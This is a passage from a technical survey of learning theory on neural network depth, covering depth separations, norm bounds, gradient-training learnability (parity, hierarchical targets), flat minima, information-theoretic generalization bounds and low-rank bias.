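The repeated tent loses its advantage under this norm. With L copies, its norm is at least 2^L·(2^L − 1) at every depth, which is over a million for ten copies. Its many teeth depend on the slope of 2. If the tent is shrunk to a height of at most 1/2, repeating it gives a single tent that is no taller.

The result extends to functions of many inputs because a deep network restricted to a line is a deep network of one variable. Along any line through the centre of the unit ball, the slope of a function with norm γ changes by at most 2γ in total, whatever the depth. The slope of a cosine wave of height 1 that completes m cycles across the ball changes by 4πm² in total. A network of any depth therefore needs a norm of at least 2πm² to represent the wave, or about 63,000 for 100 cycles.

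### Does the advantage of depth 3 survive?

Nakhleh and Nowak argue that many depth separations, including that of Parkinson and colleagues, depend on rescaling that compounds from layer to layer. They are right about the repeated tent, whose depth grows with the number of teeth. But in a network of depth 3, the rescaling can compound over only three layers.

This changes little, because Nakhleh and Nowak's inequality bounds the norm at depth D by R_D^(D/2), where R_D is the representation cost. Bob's target has a depth-3 approximation with R₃ of order d^(5/2), so its norm is at most of order d^(15/4), which is still polynomial. The norm and the representation cost agree up to a constant at depth 2, so the shallow norm is still exponential. The limit on oscillation doesn't conflict with this, because the target's frequency along any line grows only polynomially with d.

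The separation in sample size survives too. For networks of norm γ and depth D, Nakhleh and Nowak bound the Rademacher complexity by a constant times

γ · √((D + ln d)/n).

If γ is polynomial, polynomially many examples are enough for Bob, while Alice still finds it easier to memorise them. This follows from combining the two papers' results, though neither paper states it.

The table compares the three measures on both examples. The deep sawtooth uses one tent per hidden layer, and the inner-product entries are for a fixed accuracy. The exponential number of units assumes weights that are at most exponentially large.

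| Measure | Sawtooth of L tents, depth 2 | Same sawtooth, depth L + 1 | Inner-product target, depth 2 | Same target, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | about 2^L | about 3L | exponential in d | order d^(7/2) |
| Representation cost | order 4^L | bounded | exponential in d | order d^(5/2) |
| Nakhleh and Nowak's norm | order 4^L | order 4^L | exponential in d | at most order d^(15/4) |

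The measures behave differently as depth grows. Weight decay corresponds to representation cost, so it lets rescaling compound. But in deeper networks, a low representation cost gives a weaker guarantee on the gap between training and test error. A cost of 2 allows a norm product of up to 2^(D/2) at depth D, which is 2.8 at depth 3 and 1,024 at depth 20. The bounds on sample size grow with the norm product or the path norm, so a function with a low representation cost can still have a very large bound.

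*Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) describes how the effect of weight decay changes with depth. Above depth 2, the functions with representation cost at most 1 no longer form a convex set if there are at least two inputs and two outputs, so the average of two such functions can have a representation cost above 1. For a linear network of depth D, the representation cost is the sum of σ^(2/D) over the singular values σ of the matrix it computes. At depth 2, a matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and deletes the rest has the same representation cost, 2, as one that preserves two directions and deletes the rest. At depth 4, the first matrix's representation cost falls to 1.41, while the second's is still 2. Weight decay in deeper networks therefore favours transmitting fewer directions, which helps if the target depends on few directions and may hurt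 if it depends on many.

Even under Nakhleh and Nowak's norm, a third layer adds new functions once there are two or more inputs. One is the pyramid

ReLU(1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|).

A depth-3 network computes this function with 2d units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, but the function's depth-2 norm is infinite. This alone doesn't prove that depth-2 networks need more examples to learn it, because one with a moderate norm might still approximate it closely enough. Whether a fourth layer adds anything further is an open question. Nakhleh and Nowak know of no function whose norm is infinite at depth 3 but finite at some greater depth.

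### Deep or wide with a fixed number of parameters

Designers often have a fixed budget of parameters rather than unlimited width. Yang and He (2024), in *Deeper or Wider*, compare two ways to spend P parameters on a target with s bounded derivatives and d inputs. A wide network keeps its depth nearly fixed, and a deep network keeps its width nearly fixed. Apart from logarithms, their bounds on the squared test error are

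wide: P^(−2s/d) + P/n,  deep: P^(−4s/d) + P²/n.

The first term in each bound is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. The deep network gets closer to the target, but it needs more examples to pin down its parameters. Its bound is the better one when

n ≥ P^(2 + 2s/d).

The next table evaluates the bounds for 1,000 parameters, ten inputs and five derivatives, with all constants set to one.

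| Examples | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 0.0011 | 0.10 |
| 10^9 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 10^11 | 0.0010 | 0.000011 |

The deep network does better only if the number of examples exceeds the square of the number of parameters. With a million parameters, that means more than 10^12 examples. Yang and He compare only networks with fewer parameters than examples, so their comparison doesn't apply to the many modern networks with more parameters than examples.

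The condition is less strict when the loss also includes errors in the target's derivatives, as it does in some methods for solving differential equations. Including errors in second derivatives lowers the break-even point in the example from 10^9 to about 6 × 10^7 examples.

If P can be chosen to suit the sample, the deep network's advantage in test error disappears. Both networks then reach Stone's minimax rate and differ only in size. With a billion examples, the formulas give about 32,000 parameters for the wide network and 180 for the deep one. But the deep network needs fewer parameters because it packs many bits into each weight, a technique Mao and Xu criticised, so it may not use less memory.

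Yang and He also compared a network of depth 2 and width 20 with one of depth 5 and width 10 in a small experiment. With plenty of data, the deep network had a lower mean test error (0.00037) than the shallow one (0.00062). With little data, the shallow network had the lower error (0.0015 against 0.0050), and the deep network's results varied widely between runs. The results match the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because the experiment used only two small networks, which differed in both depth and width.

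## Whether gradient training finds the compositional solution

The sample-size theorems for compositional targets assume that training finds the network with the lowest error, or the lowest penalised error, in its class. Gradient descent may not find it, because it only takes small steps that lower the training error and stalls when no small step does. It stalls at the first step on some compositional targets, but provably learns others from a moderate number of examples. Most of these results are about test error, but those on flat minima are mainly about the gap between training and test error.

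### Targets on which shallow networks can only guess

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies classification tasks built from sets that approximate fractals such as the Cantor set. Positive examples lie inside the set and negative examples lie in the gaps. The Cantor set is approximated by removing the middle third of the unit interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. For a set made with 50 rounds of removal, a network of width 10 and depth 101 can classify every example correctly, because it can undo the rounds one at a time by folding the pieces on top of each other. A shallow network needs more than 12 million units to do the same.

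Whether gradient descent can find the deep solution depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. If they all come from the smallest gaps, then for a randomly initialised network of depth 101 and width 100, the gradient averaged over the data distribution is exactly zero with 99% probability. The pieces left after 49 rounds have a total length of about 2 × 10^(−9), so probably no unit has its kink inside any of them, and the network's output is a straight line on each piece. Positive examples fill the outer thirds of each piece and negative examples the middle third, and a straight line has the same average over both. Any small change to the weights therefore changes the average output equally for both classes.

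This example is extreme, since the final pieces are only about 10^(−24) long. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also trained networks on a two-dimensional version with five levels and 50,000 examples. When the negative examples came from gaps of every size, deeper networks had lower test error, and a wide network of depth 5 made almost no mistakes. Accuracy dropped sharply when most of the negative examples came from the smallest gaps. They conjectured that gradient training fails on any task where shallow networks can barely beat guessing, even with a deep network that could represent the solution.

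*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this rule with depth 3 in place of depth 2. A network weakly approximates a target if it beats a trivial guess by at least one over a polynomial in the problem size. If no depth-3 network does this, gradient descent on a deeper network with polynomially many weights makes almost no progress in polynomially many steps.

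Each coordinate of the gradient measures a correlation between the labels and the network's sensitivity to one weight. At standard initial weights, that sensitivity is a Lipschitz function of the input, so a wide enough depth-3 network can approximate it. If no depth-3 network correlates with the labels, every coordinate of the gradient is therefore close to zero. This is the case for Telgarsky's sawtooth, so gradient descent can't learn it at any depth, even with a network that could represent it.

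The theorem is informative only when there are few inputs, because the width of the depth-3 networks may be exponential in the number of inputs. It also assumes exact gradients over the whole distribution and smooth activations instead of ReLU. Malach and colleagues note that extending it to gradients from single examples would be hard, because Abbe and Sandon proved that a suitably constructed network trained that way can carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm.

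The rule still allows milder depth separations. Shallow networks seem to do somewhat better than guessing on the targets that Eldan and Shamir, and later Daniely, used to separate depth 2 from depth 3. Malach and colleagues left open whether gradient training can learn those targets accurately. Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023) report in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* that Safran and Lee studied a related target in 2022, which indicates whether the input's length exceeds a threshold. Gradient descent on a depth-3 network learns this target efficiently, but shallow networks of polynomial size can't approximate it closely.

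### Training that leaves the features fixed

Depth also brings little benefit if the weights hardly move during training. A very wide network then acts as a kernel method whose features depend only on the random initial weights. The kernel's eigenvalues measure how easily it fits functions of each frequency. For fully connected ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere, Bietti and Bach (2020) proved in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that these eigenvalues shrink at the same rate whether the network is deep or shallow. Depth changes the constants but not the set of functions that the kernel can represent. For these networks, any larger advantage of depth has to come from training that changes the features.

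### Flat minima and small weights

Even in a shallow network, training can fit the data well and still reach a poor solution. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, so training with large steps can settle only at flat minima. According to a long-standing theory, this bias towards flat minima explains why large networks generalise.

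Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, tested this theory for shallow networks with inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball. They bounded the largest gap between training and test error among all sufficiently flat solutions. With n examples, this gap falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithms, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). For solutions that minimise the training error with weight decay, they quote a rate of about n^(−1/4). The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the gap at each rate.

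| Inputs d | Flat minima, lower bound | Flat minima, upper bound | Small weights, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 4,096 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 4 million | 16 |
| 100 | 2 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^60 | 16 |

Flatness limits a weighted version of the F1 norm. If aⱼ is the output weight of unit j after scaling its inner weights to length 1, then a flat solution satisfies

Σ |aⱼ|·gⱼ ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + 2·(root-mean-square training error).

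The factor gⱼ is small for units that few examples activate. For a unit that switches on at distance t from the centre of the ball, gⱼ is of order (1 − t)^(d+2). With ten inputs and t = 0.9, that is about 10^(−12), so the unit can have a very large weight and hardly affect the flatness. A high-dimensional ball has room for exponentially many of these units near its surface, each fitting the noise in a few examples. Ordinary weight decay penalises the weights of all units equally, however few examples activate them.

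Liang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a network with 2,048 units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The squared error against the noiseless target was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had largely memorised the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055. The comparison changed two settings at once, but the rarely active units match the theory's prediction.

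A follow-up, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025), finds that whether data avoid this problem depends on how easily single units can cut off small groups of examples. If the inputs lie in a mixture of m-dimensional balls, the bound on the gap for flat solutions falls as n^(−1/(2m+4)), however many coordinates the inputs have. For a mixture of line segments (m = 1), halving the bound takes 64 times as much data.

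Inputs on a sphere are the worst case because a separate unit can isolate each example. A network with no more units than examples can then fit any labels, and the curvature stays close to 1 in large samples. Flatness alone therefore doesn't prevent memorisation for these inputs unless the step size is about 2 or more.

Low-dimensional data help gradient training as well as the idealised learners in the earlier theorems. In an experiment with 50 inputs and noise of variance 1, the error relative to the noiseless target was 1.02 for inputs on a sphere and 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines. Networks trained on 30,000 MNIST images also fitted little of the noise for tens of thousands of steps, while networks trained on random Gaussian inputs fitted it quickly. But these results cover only shallow networks, and nobody has yet extended them to deeper ones.

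### Finding a polynomial inside another

Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can find one kind of hidden intermediate function. Their target is g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in d independent normal variables and g is a polynomial of degree q in one variable. A kernel method treats the target as a general polynomial of degree kq and needs about d^(kq) examples. A depth-3 network trained in two stages needs only about d^k, as many as learning p directly would take.

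The first stage leaves the first layer at its random starting weights and trains the weights that combine that layer's units into a single number. This amounts to finding the polynomial of degree k that best fits the labels. The second stage passes that number through another hidden layer and trains only the output weights, using fresh examples. This stage needs few examples because it only has to learn a function of one variable.

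The first stage is not given the value of p, but the best-fitting polynomial is almost exactly a multiple of p. Wang and colleagues assume that p is a sum of many independent terms, so its value z is approximately normal. The multiplier is then the average slope of g, written E[g′(z)]. If g(z) = z³, the average slope is 3, and 3z accounts for 60% of the variance of z³. If g(z) = z² − 1, the positive and negative slopes cancel and the average is zero. The best-fitting polynomial of degree k then contains almost no information about p, so the theorem requires a nonzero average slope.

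In their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained all the weights at once with a standard optimiser. Both p and g had degree 3, and the number of inputs, d, ranged from 16 to 40. About d³ examples were enough to bring the test error close to zero, and the network's intermediate number then closely matched p. For 40 inputs, d³ is 64,000, while the formula for kernel methods gives 40^9, or about 3 × 10^14.

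These results prove an advantage over kernel methods, but not over shallow networks that learn features. Existing guarantees for shallow networks cover only targets that depend on a few directions, but training could still succeed on other targets. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) compares deep and shallow networks directly, for Gaussian inputs in the limit of very high dimension. Its targets are built in levels, each depending on fewer variables than the one before. Gradient descent reduces the problem to a series of lower-dimensional ones, and the deep network learns from far fewer examples than shallow networks need.

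A target may also combine several hidden functions. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (2024) covers targets that apply a polynomial g of degree q to r quadratic functions of the d inputs. One gradient step on about d⁴ examples recovers the space spanned by the quadratics. The number of further examples needed to learn g depends on r and q but not on d. Kernel methods need about d^(2q) examples, so the network needs a lower power of d when q is at least 3.

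### Detecting synonyms by counting

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies targets with more levels using an artificial grammar called the random hierarchy model. Each class label expands into a short string of symbols, each symbol expands into a string of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Every label or symbol has m alternative expansions, called synonyms, and no two symbols share an expansion. The learner receives only the lowest-level string and has to predict the class label.

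With strings of length 2 and three levels, an input has eight symbols. If there are eight classes, eight synonyms and eight symbols per level, the model produces 8^8 different inputs, or about 17 million. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks learned such tasks from about

(number of classes) · m^L

examples, which is 4,096 here. With a fourth level, the formula gives about 33,000 out of 3 × 10^14 possible inputs. For fixed m, the number of examples grows only as a power of the input length. Fully connected networks gave similar results if they had more layers than the grammar has levels.

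Shallow networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with input length. However, they were tested only with two levels and inputs of four symbols. There, the number of possible inputs grows like m⁴, while the number of examples deep networks need grows like m³, so the exponential gap is an extrapolation. Deep networks whose weights barely moved during training also faced the curse of dimensionality, even when their architecture matched the grammar.

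The networks learn which strings are synonyms from how often each string occurs in each class. Synonyms stand for the same higher-level symbol, so in each position they occur equally often in any given class. Strings that aren't synonyms usually occur at different rates, because the grammar's rules are random. In the three-level example, each of the 64 valid pairs arises in about 8 of the 512 ways to generate the first pair of a given class, so its frequency varies between classes by roughly 1/√8, or 35%. A sample of 4,096 also contains about 8 examples of each combination of pair and class, which gives a sampling error of 35%. The differences therefore become detectable at about this sample size, and the same calculation for other grammars gives the formula above.

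Once a network treats synonyms alike, it has in effect replaced each string with a single symbol and can treat the shorter input in the same way. Measurements of the hidden layers support this account. At about the predicted sample size, the second layer stopped responding to swaps between the lowest-level synonyms, and at about the same size, later layers stopped responding to swaps at higher levels.

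Cagnetta and colleagues proved the first step only for a simplified shallow network given one string and trained for one gradient step. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved that, under mild conditions, a deep convolutional network learns these models efficiently through gradient-based training on inputs and class labels alone.

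Cagnetta and colleagues also applied their formula to CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it predicts that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. The numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses, so the agreement is only weak evidence that photographs have this structure.

### Parity leaves nothing to detect

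In both the hidden polynomial and the grammar, each intermediate function is correlated with the final label, so training can detect it before learning the rest of the target. Cagnetta and colleagues removed these correlations by choosing rules under which every string is equally common in every class. Deep convolutional networks then performed close to chance, particularly with larger vocabularies, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

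The simplest target of this kind is parity. The input is 64 numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the numbers in an unknown subset. Parity is a composition of two-variable multiplications, and even a shallow network can represent it with about 64 units. Each example gives a linear equation in binary arithmetic, and solving just 74 of these equations identifies the subset with 99.9% probability.

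Gradient descent can't use this information, because a partly correct subset is no better than a wrong one. If the product leaves out a single relevant number, it agrees with the label exactly half the time. More generally, any two different parities are uncorrelated, as are the waves that a modest number of fixed features can't capture. By the same argument, the squared correlation between a parity and the network's sensitivity to one weight is at most 2^(−64) on average over all 2^64 parities. Detecting a correlation that small by averaging takes about 2^64, or 2 × 10^19, examples.

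Malach and colleagues proved a broader result for statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, each with a small error. Such an algorithm can efficiently do better than guessing on a class of targets if and only if some kernel method with polynomially many fixed features can. No such kernel method exists for parities. A small shallow network can represent parity exactly, so parity also shows that a good shallow approximation isn't enough to make a target learnable by gradient descent.

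### Labels for every level

Training can still succeed on such targets if the data include the intermediate results. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proved this for examples with many yes-or-no labels each. The labels form a hierarchy that the learner doesn't know. In a picture, the lowest labels might record dark regions or curved lines, and a higher one might record a leaf. Each lowest-level label is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most K in the input, and each higher label is the sign of such a polynomial in the labels below it.

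Daniely trains a residual network one block at a time. Each block applies a fixed random layer and then a trained layer that starts at zero, and adds the result to its input. An untrained block therefore outputs its input unchanged. Training a block with everything else fixed is a convex problem, so gradient descent can solve it.

The first block learns the lowest labels. Its outputs have the right signs but may be far from +1 or −1, which could mislead the next level. Further blocks push them closer to those values, and the error shrinks exponentially with each one. When the outputs are accurate enough, the next block can learn the second level, and the process repeats. For N labels, D blocks and n examples, the expected share of new inputs with any wrong label is at most of order

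D² · (M + 1)⁴ · N^(2K+1) / (γ^(2K+4) · n),

apart from logarithms. Here M limits the size of the polynomials' coefficients, and γ, which is at most 1/32, measures how much error in the lower labels each polynomial can tolerate.

For fixed K, the bound is polynomial in all these quantities, but it is far too large to be practical. With 100 labels, K = 2, the most favourable values of M and γ, and the unspecified constants set to one, it requires more than 10^29 examples even for a single level. The network would also need over 2,000 blocks per level.

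Daniely's theorem matters more for the range of targets it covers, which includes any circuit of polynomial size, provided that the labels include the output of every gate. Earlier results of this kind were limited to targets that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. Parity qualifies if the data include the running products, because each one depends only on the previous product and one more input. Even a cipher qualifies if the data include every intermediate bit. The theorem is a precise version of the argument by Danhofer and colleagues that a composition becomes learnable when the learner has training data for each part.

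The labels don't have to match the gates exactly. Daniely also considers a teacher who can't describe the circuit in full but supplies many labels at every level, each a majority vote over a few randomly chosen gates. With enough of these labels, the hierarchy has the required form with high probability. Daniely suggests that the internet provides something similar for language models, because people there have described the world at many levels of detail. But the theorem requires every training example to have all of its labels, and in practice a picture labelled "dog" usually isn't also labelled "animal". Daniely leaves learning from such incomplete labels to future work.

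## Arguments that depth itself narrows the gap between training and test error

Most norm-based bounds on the generalization gap grow with every added layer, which suggests that depth can reduce test error only by lowering the training error. Some theorists argue instead that added layers narrow the gap, either because each layer discards information about the training examples or because deep networks favour simple functions.

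### Layers that discard information

The mutual information I(A; B) between two random quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the trained weights W share little information with the training sample S, the network can't have memorised much of the sample. For losses between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky proved that the expected gap between training and test error is at most √(I(S; W)/(2n)), where n is the number of training examples and information is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

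Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*, add a factor for depth. If each of k hidden layers loses information, their bound is

expected gap ≤ η^(k/2) · √(I(S; W)/2n),

where η, which is below 1, is the average factor by which a layer reduces the information. With 10,000 examples and an information of 1,000, the square root is 0.22. If η is 0.8, the bound is 0.07 for ten hidden layers and 0.02 for twenty.

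To derive this, fix the weights of the hidden layers. They turn the sample S into hidden vectors T₁, then T₂, and so on up to T_k, and only the output layer, with weights h, remains to be learned. Xu and Raginsky's theorem, applied to the output layer alone, limits the gap to √(I(T_k; h)/2n). According to the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information, so

I(T_k; h) ≤ I(T_{k−1}; h) ≤ … ≤ I(S; h).

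A stronger version of the inequality, for noisy processing, multiplies the information by a factor below 1 at every step. Zhang and colleagues apply it to every layer whose output doesn't determine its input, which includes convolutional and pooling layers. With k such layers, the factors multiply to η^k under the square root.

The first step of this derivation is wrong for networks that train their hidden layers. The trained hidden weights were fitted to the training examples, so once we fix those weights, the examples are no longer typical draws from the data distribution. Suppose we freeze the output layer at random weights and train only the hidden layers. Then h shares no information with the sample, so the first step implies a gap of zero. But large hidden layers can still memorise random labels, which produces a large gap.

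The step from layer to layer is also a problem, because the factor in the stronger inequality is 1 for deterministic layers, as He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024) point out in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. For example, a layer that deletes the last pixel of every image loses information, but none that matters to output weights that depend only on the other pixels. Without noise in the layers, the bound therefore reduces to Xu and Raginsky's, which has no factor for depth.

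Even if a factor of this kind were correct, it would apply only to the gap between training and test error. Zhang and colleagues say that the training error rises if the layers discard information needed to fit the data. With infinitely many lossy layers, the last hidden vector carries no information about the label, so the gap is zero but the network does no better than guessing. On this account, more layers help only while they discard information the task doesn't need.

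The information I(S; W) may also change with depth, since more weights can store more about the sample. If it grew in proportion to k, the bound would be proportional to √(k·η^k). For η = 0.8, the bound would rise until about the fifth layer and then fall. For η = 0.99, it would rise until about the hundredth. Zhang and colleagues note that in the worst case the information grows in proportion to n. In that case, more data don't shrink the bound.

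### Comparing the layers of one network

He and colleagues prove a sounder version. For each layer, they add two terms: the information that the later weights hold about that layer's output, and a measure of how much the distribution of the layer's outputs differs between training examples and new ones. The second term accounts for the training of the hidden layers, which Zhang and colleagues' proof leaves out. The resulting bound on the gap never increases from one layer to the next, so the last layer gives the tightest bound. But the theorem only compares layers within a single trained network. Adding a layer produces a different network with different weights, and the theorem doesn't determine which network has the smaller bound.

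They worked out the bound in closed form for one problem, in which each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The network is linear up to a final squashing function, and its weight matrices multiply to the average of label times input. With a loss of at most 4, the bound at layer l is

2 · √( r · (ln(n/(n − 1)) − 1/n) + d/n ),

where r is the expected rank of the product of the first l matrices. The rank can only fall from layer to layer, but its coefficient is roughly 1/(2n²), so it hardly matters. With 100 examples in ten dimensions, the bound is 0.634 at the input and 0.633 at the output. The output is a single number whatever the depth, so r is always 1 there and the tightest bound is the same for 2 layers as for 200.

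The second bound in the paper uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one must move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. At each layer, He and colleagues multiply the distance between training and test outputs by the norm product of the later layers, or by 1 if that product is less than 1. The layer with the smallest result, which they call the generalization funnel layer, sets the bound. In their example, a ten-layer linear network of width 2, they scaled the weights so that the signal was small by the third, fifth or seventh layer, and the funnel appeared at that layer. All three versions compute the same classifier for a given sample, and so have the same gap, but their funnels are at different layers because the scaling is spread differently over the network.

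He and colleagues add noise to get a real contraction. Dropout, for example, sets each unit to zero with some probability p during training. The information disappears only if all the units in a layer drop out at once, so a layer of width h has a contraction factor of 1 − p^h. At p = 1/2 and width 10, halving the information takes about 710 layers. At width 100, it takes about 10^30. The labels enter the loss without passing through the layers, so the information the weights contain about them doesn't shrink with depth and remains as a term in the bound.

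He and colleagues also compared small noisy networks whose weights could take only finitely many values. Inserting an extra hidden layer into a network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and 2 outputs lowered the bound if the new layer was narrow enough, and a width of 1 lowered it most. But putting a layer of width 1 before the old one also cuts the number of weights from 240 to 70, and they bounded the information by counting weights. They don't claim the result holds broadly.

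Their best case for depth is the Gibbs algorithm, which draws weights at random with a probability that falls exponentially with α times the training error. The information in the weights then stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the architecture, so extra layers can't inflate it. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

(α/4n) · √(c·H + 1 − c),

where H is the product of the layers' noise factors and c, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of the information concerns the inputs and not the labels. Depth drives H towards zero. If c is 3/4, that halves the bound at most, and a learner that fits the data closely needs a large α. At α = n the bound starts from 1/4.

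### A preference for low rank

Depth might also narrow the gap through weight decay. In deeper linear networks, weight decay favours transmitting fewer directions, because a singular value σ adds σ^(2/D) to the representation cost at depth D. The table shows how this amount changes with depth.

| Singular value | Depth 2 | Depth 20 | Depth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
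| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

At depth 200, every nonzero singular value, large or small, adds about 1 to the penalty, so the total is close to the matrix's rank.

*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) extends this to nonlinear networks. The bottleneck rank of a function f is the smallest number k for which f(x) = h(g(x)) with g(x) a vector of k numbers. Any function of the squared length ‖x‖² has bottleneck rank at most 1, even with 100 inputs. The Jacobian rank, a local version, is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can respond to small changes in the input. It never exceeds the bottleneck rank but can be smaller. For example, if f sends each point of a flat ring to the nearest point on its outer edge, the output can move only along the edge, so the Jacobian rank is 1. The bottleneck rank is 2, because no single continuous coordinate describes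 a whole circle.

Jacot proved that as depth goes to infinity, the suitably rescaled representation cost lies between these two ranks. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) obtains the same two limits for infinitely deep residual networks, as a parameter of the cost goes to zero. Weight decay in a very deep network therefore favours functions that can be computed through few intermediate variables, like the map from 15 inputs to 3 numbers in the accordion-network experiments. If the target has this form, this preference should reduce the number of examples needed.

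But too much depth can push the rank too low. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set without conflicting labels by projecting the inputs onto a line where no two distinct inputs coincide, then interpolating along it. Its rescaled cost at depth D is at most 1 + C/D, where C depends on the sample. If the true rank is above 1, then for a fixed sample and enough layers, this function has a lower rescaled cost than one of the correct rank, but it would usually have a high test error. Jacot showed that C grows without limit in this case as the sample grows, so with plenty of data the problem arises only in extremely deep networks.

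### Networks drawn at random

If the architecture itself favours simple functions, even a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data should generalise well. Guess and check tests this by drawing random weights until a network fits the training set. All such networks have a training error near zero, so the gap between training and test error is almost equal to the test error.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) analyses guess and check for matrix factorization. The learner receives some weighted sums of the entries of an unknown low-rank matrix and must predict other weighted sums. It represents the matrix as a product of random matrices, optionally with a nonlinear activation between them. The depth is the number of matrices in the product.

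Width hurts guess and check in this setting. For linear, tanh and other antisymmetric activations, the entries of a very wide product behave like independent Gaussian variables, so matching the training sums gives no information about the rest. Alexander and colleagues proved that, as width grows, guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, any advantage over such a draw shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Gradient descent from small initial weights provably succeeds on such problems at depth 2, so the choice of optimiser matters here.

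Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others. If each matrix stretches that direction 1.5 times as much on average, ten matrices stretch it about 58 times as much. The product is then nearly a rank-one matrix, and two rank-one matrices that agree on suitable training sums must be close to each other. For linear networks, the probability that the test error exceeds a fixed multiple of the permitted training error falls at least as fast as 1/depth. The theorem behind this bound assumes that the target matrix has rank one and that each random product is rescaled to norm 1. Depth helps here because it makes the product close to rank one, like the target. The theorem doesn't cover targets of higher rank, for which this bias towards rank one could do harm.

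In the experiments, the unknown matrix was 5 by 5 with rank one, and the learner saw 15 sums. Over eight trials per setting, guess and check got worse as width increased at depth 2. At width 5, it improved with depth up to ten layers, the most tested, and approached the performance of gradient descent. This held for linear, tanh and leaky ReLU activations, although the theorems don't cover leaky ReLU. Ordinary ReLU needed too many draws to test.

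Evidence from ordinary nonlinear networks suggests the opposite. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of overparameterized networks. According to Alexander and colleagues, greater depth worsened generalisation for both guess and check and gradient descent, while greater width helped only gradient descent. Peleg and Hein cautioned that confounding factors may explain the result for depth. They had found such factors in an earlier study by Chiang and others, in which guess and check matched gradient descent.

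Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a guarantee for ReLU networks of any depth. They draw the weights uniformly from all settings within fixed limits that fit the data, in a network of width W and depth D. If a smaller network of width w and depth ℓ can represent the target, the share of new inputs on which the drawn network is noticeably wrong is at most of order

w·ℓ·W·D/n,

apart from logarithms. The proof compares volumes in the space of weights. To embed the small network in the large one, give every surplus unit a strongly negative offset so that it always outputs zero. The weights leading out of surplus units can then take any value, and only about wW of the W² weights in each layer must stay within narrow ranges. Good networks therefore fill at least a share of about e^(−wWDb) of the space, where b is ℓ times a logarithm. A network that is wrong on a share t of all inputs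 fits n random examples with a probability of at most about e^(−tn). Once tn is well above wWDb, nearly all the networks that fit are good ones.

For a target of width 5 and depth 3 inside a network of width 100 and depth 10, a bound of 0.1 requires about 150,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Counting all the weights, as the VC dimension does, gives 10 million. Surplus layers raise this bound less than they raised older ones, but doubling the network's depth D still doubles it, so the bound doesn't show that surplus layers are useful.

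Depth helps with wrong labels in that a deeper network needs less extra width to memorise them. The proof adds a part to the small network that memorises the m corrupted examples, m/D in each layer. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error can stay at order W·ε, up to factors from the small network and logarithms. At ε = 1%, that is about 0.1 for a width of 10, but about 1 for a width of 100, which makes the bound useless.

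Madhow and Wang also apply their method to targets with a bounded Barron norm. For d inputs, they fix the width above 2d + 3 and choose a depth that suits the sample. A network drawn at random from those that fit the data then has a squared error of order n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the rate implied by the entropy of the class. So avoiding the curse of dimensionality on these targets doesn't require a clever optimiser, although nobody could carry out the random draw in practice.

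### The geometry of later layers

Other researchers look for the benefit of depth in how trained layers transform the data. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, bound the gap between training and test error using the intrinsic dimension q of a layer's outputs. The main term is n^(−1/q) times a factor that includes the Lipschitz constant of the layers after it. If deeper layers compress the data into fewer dimensions, q falls and the bound improves.

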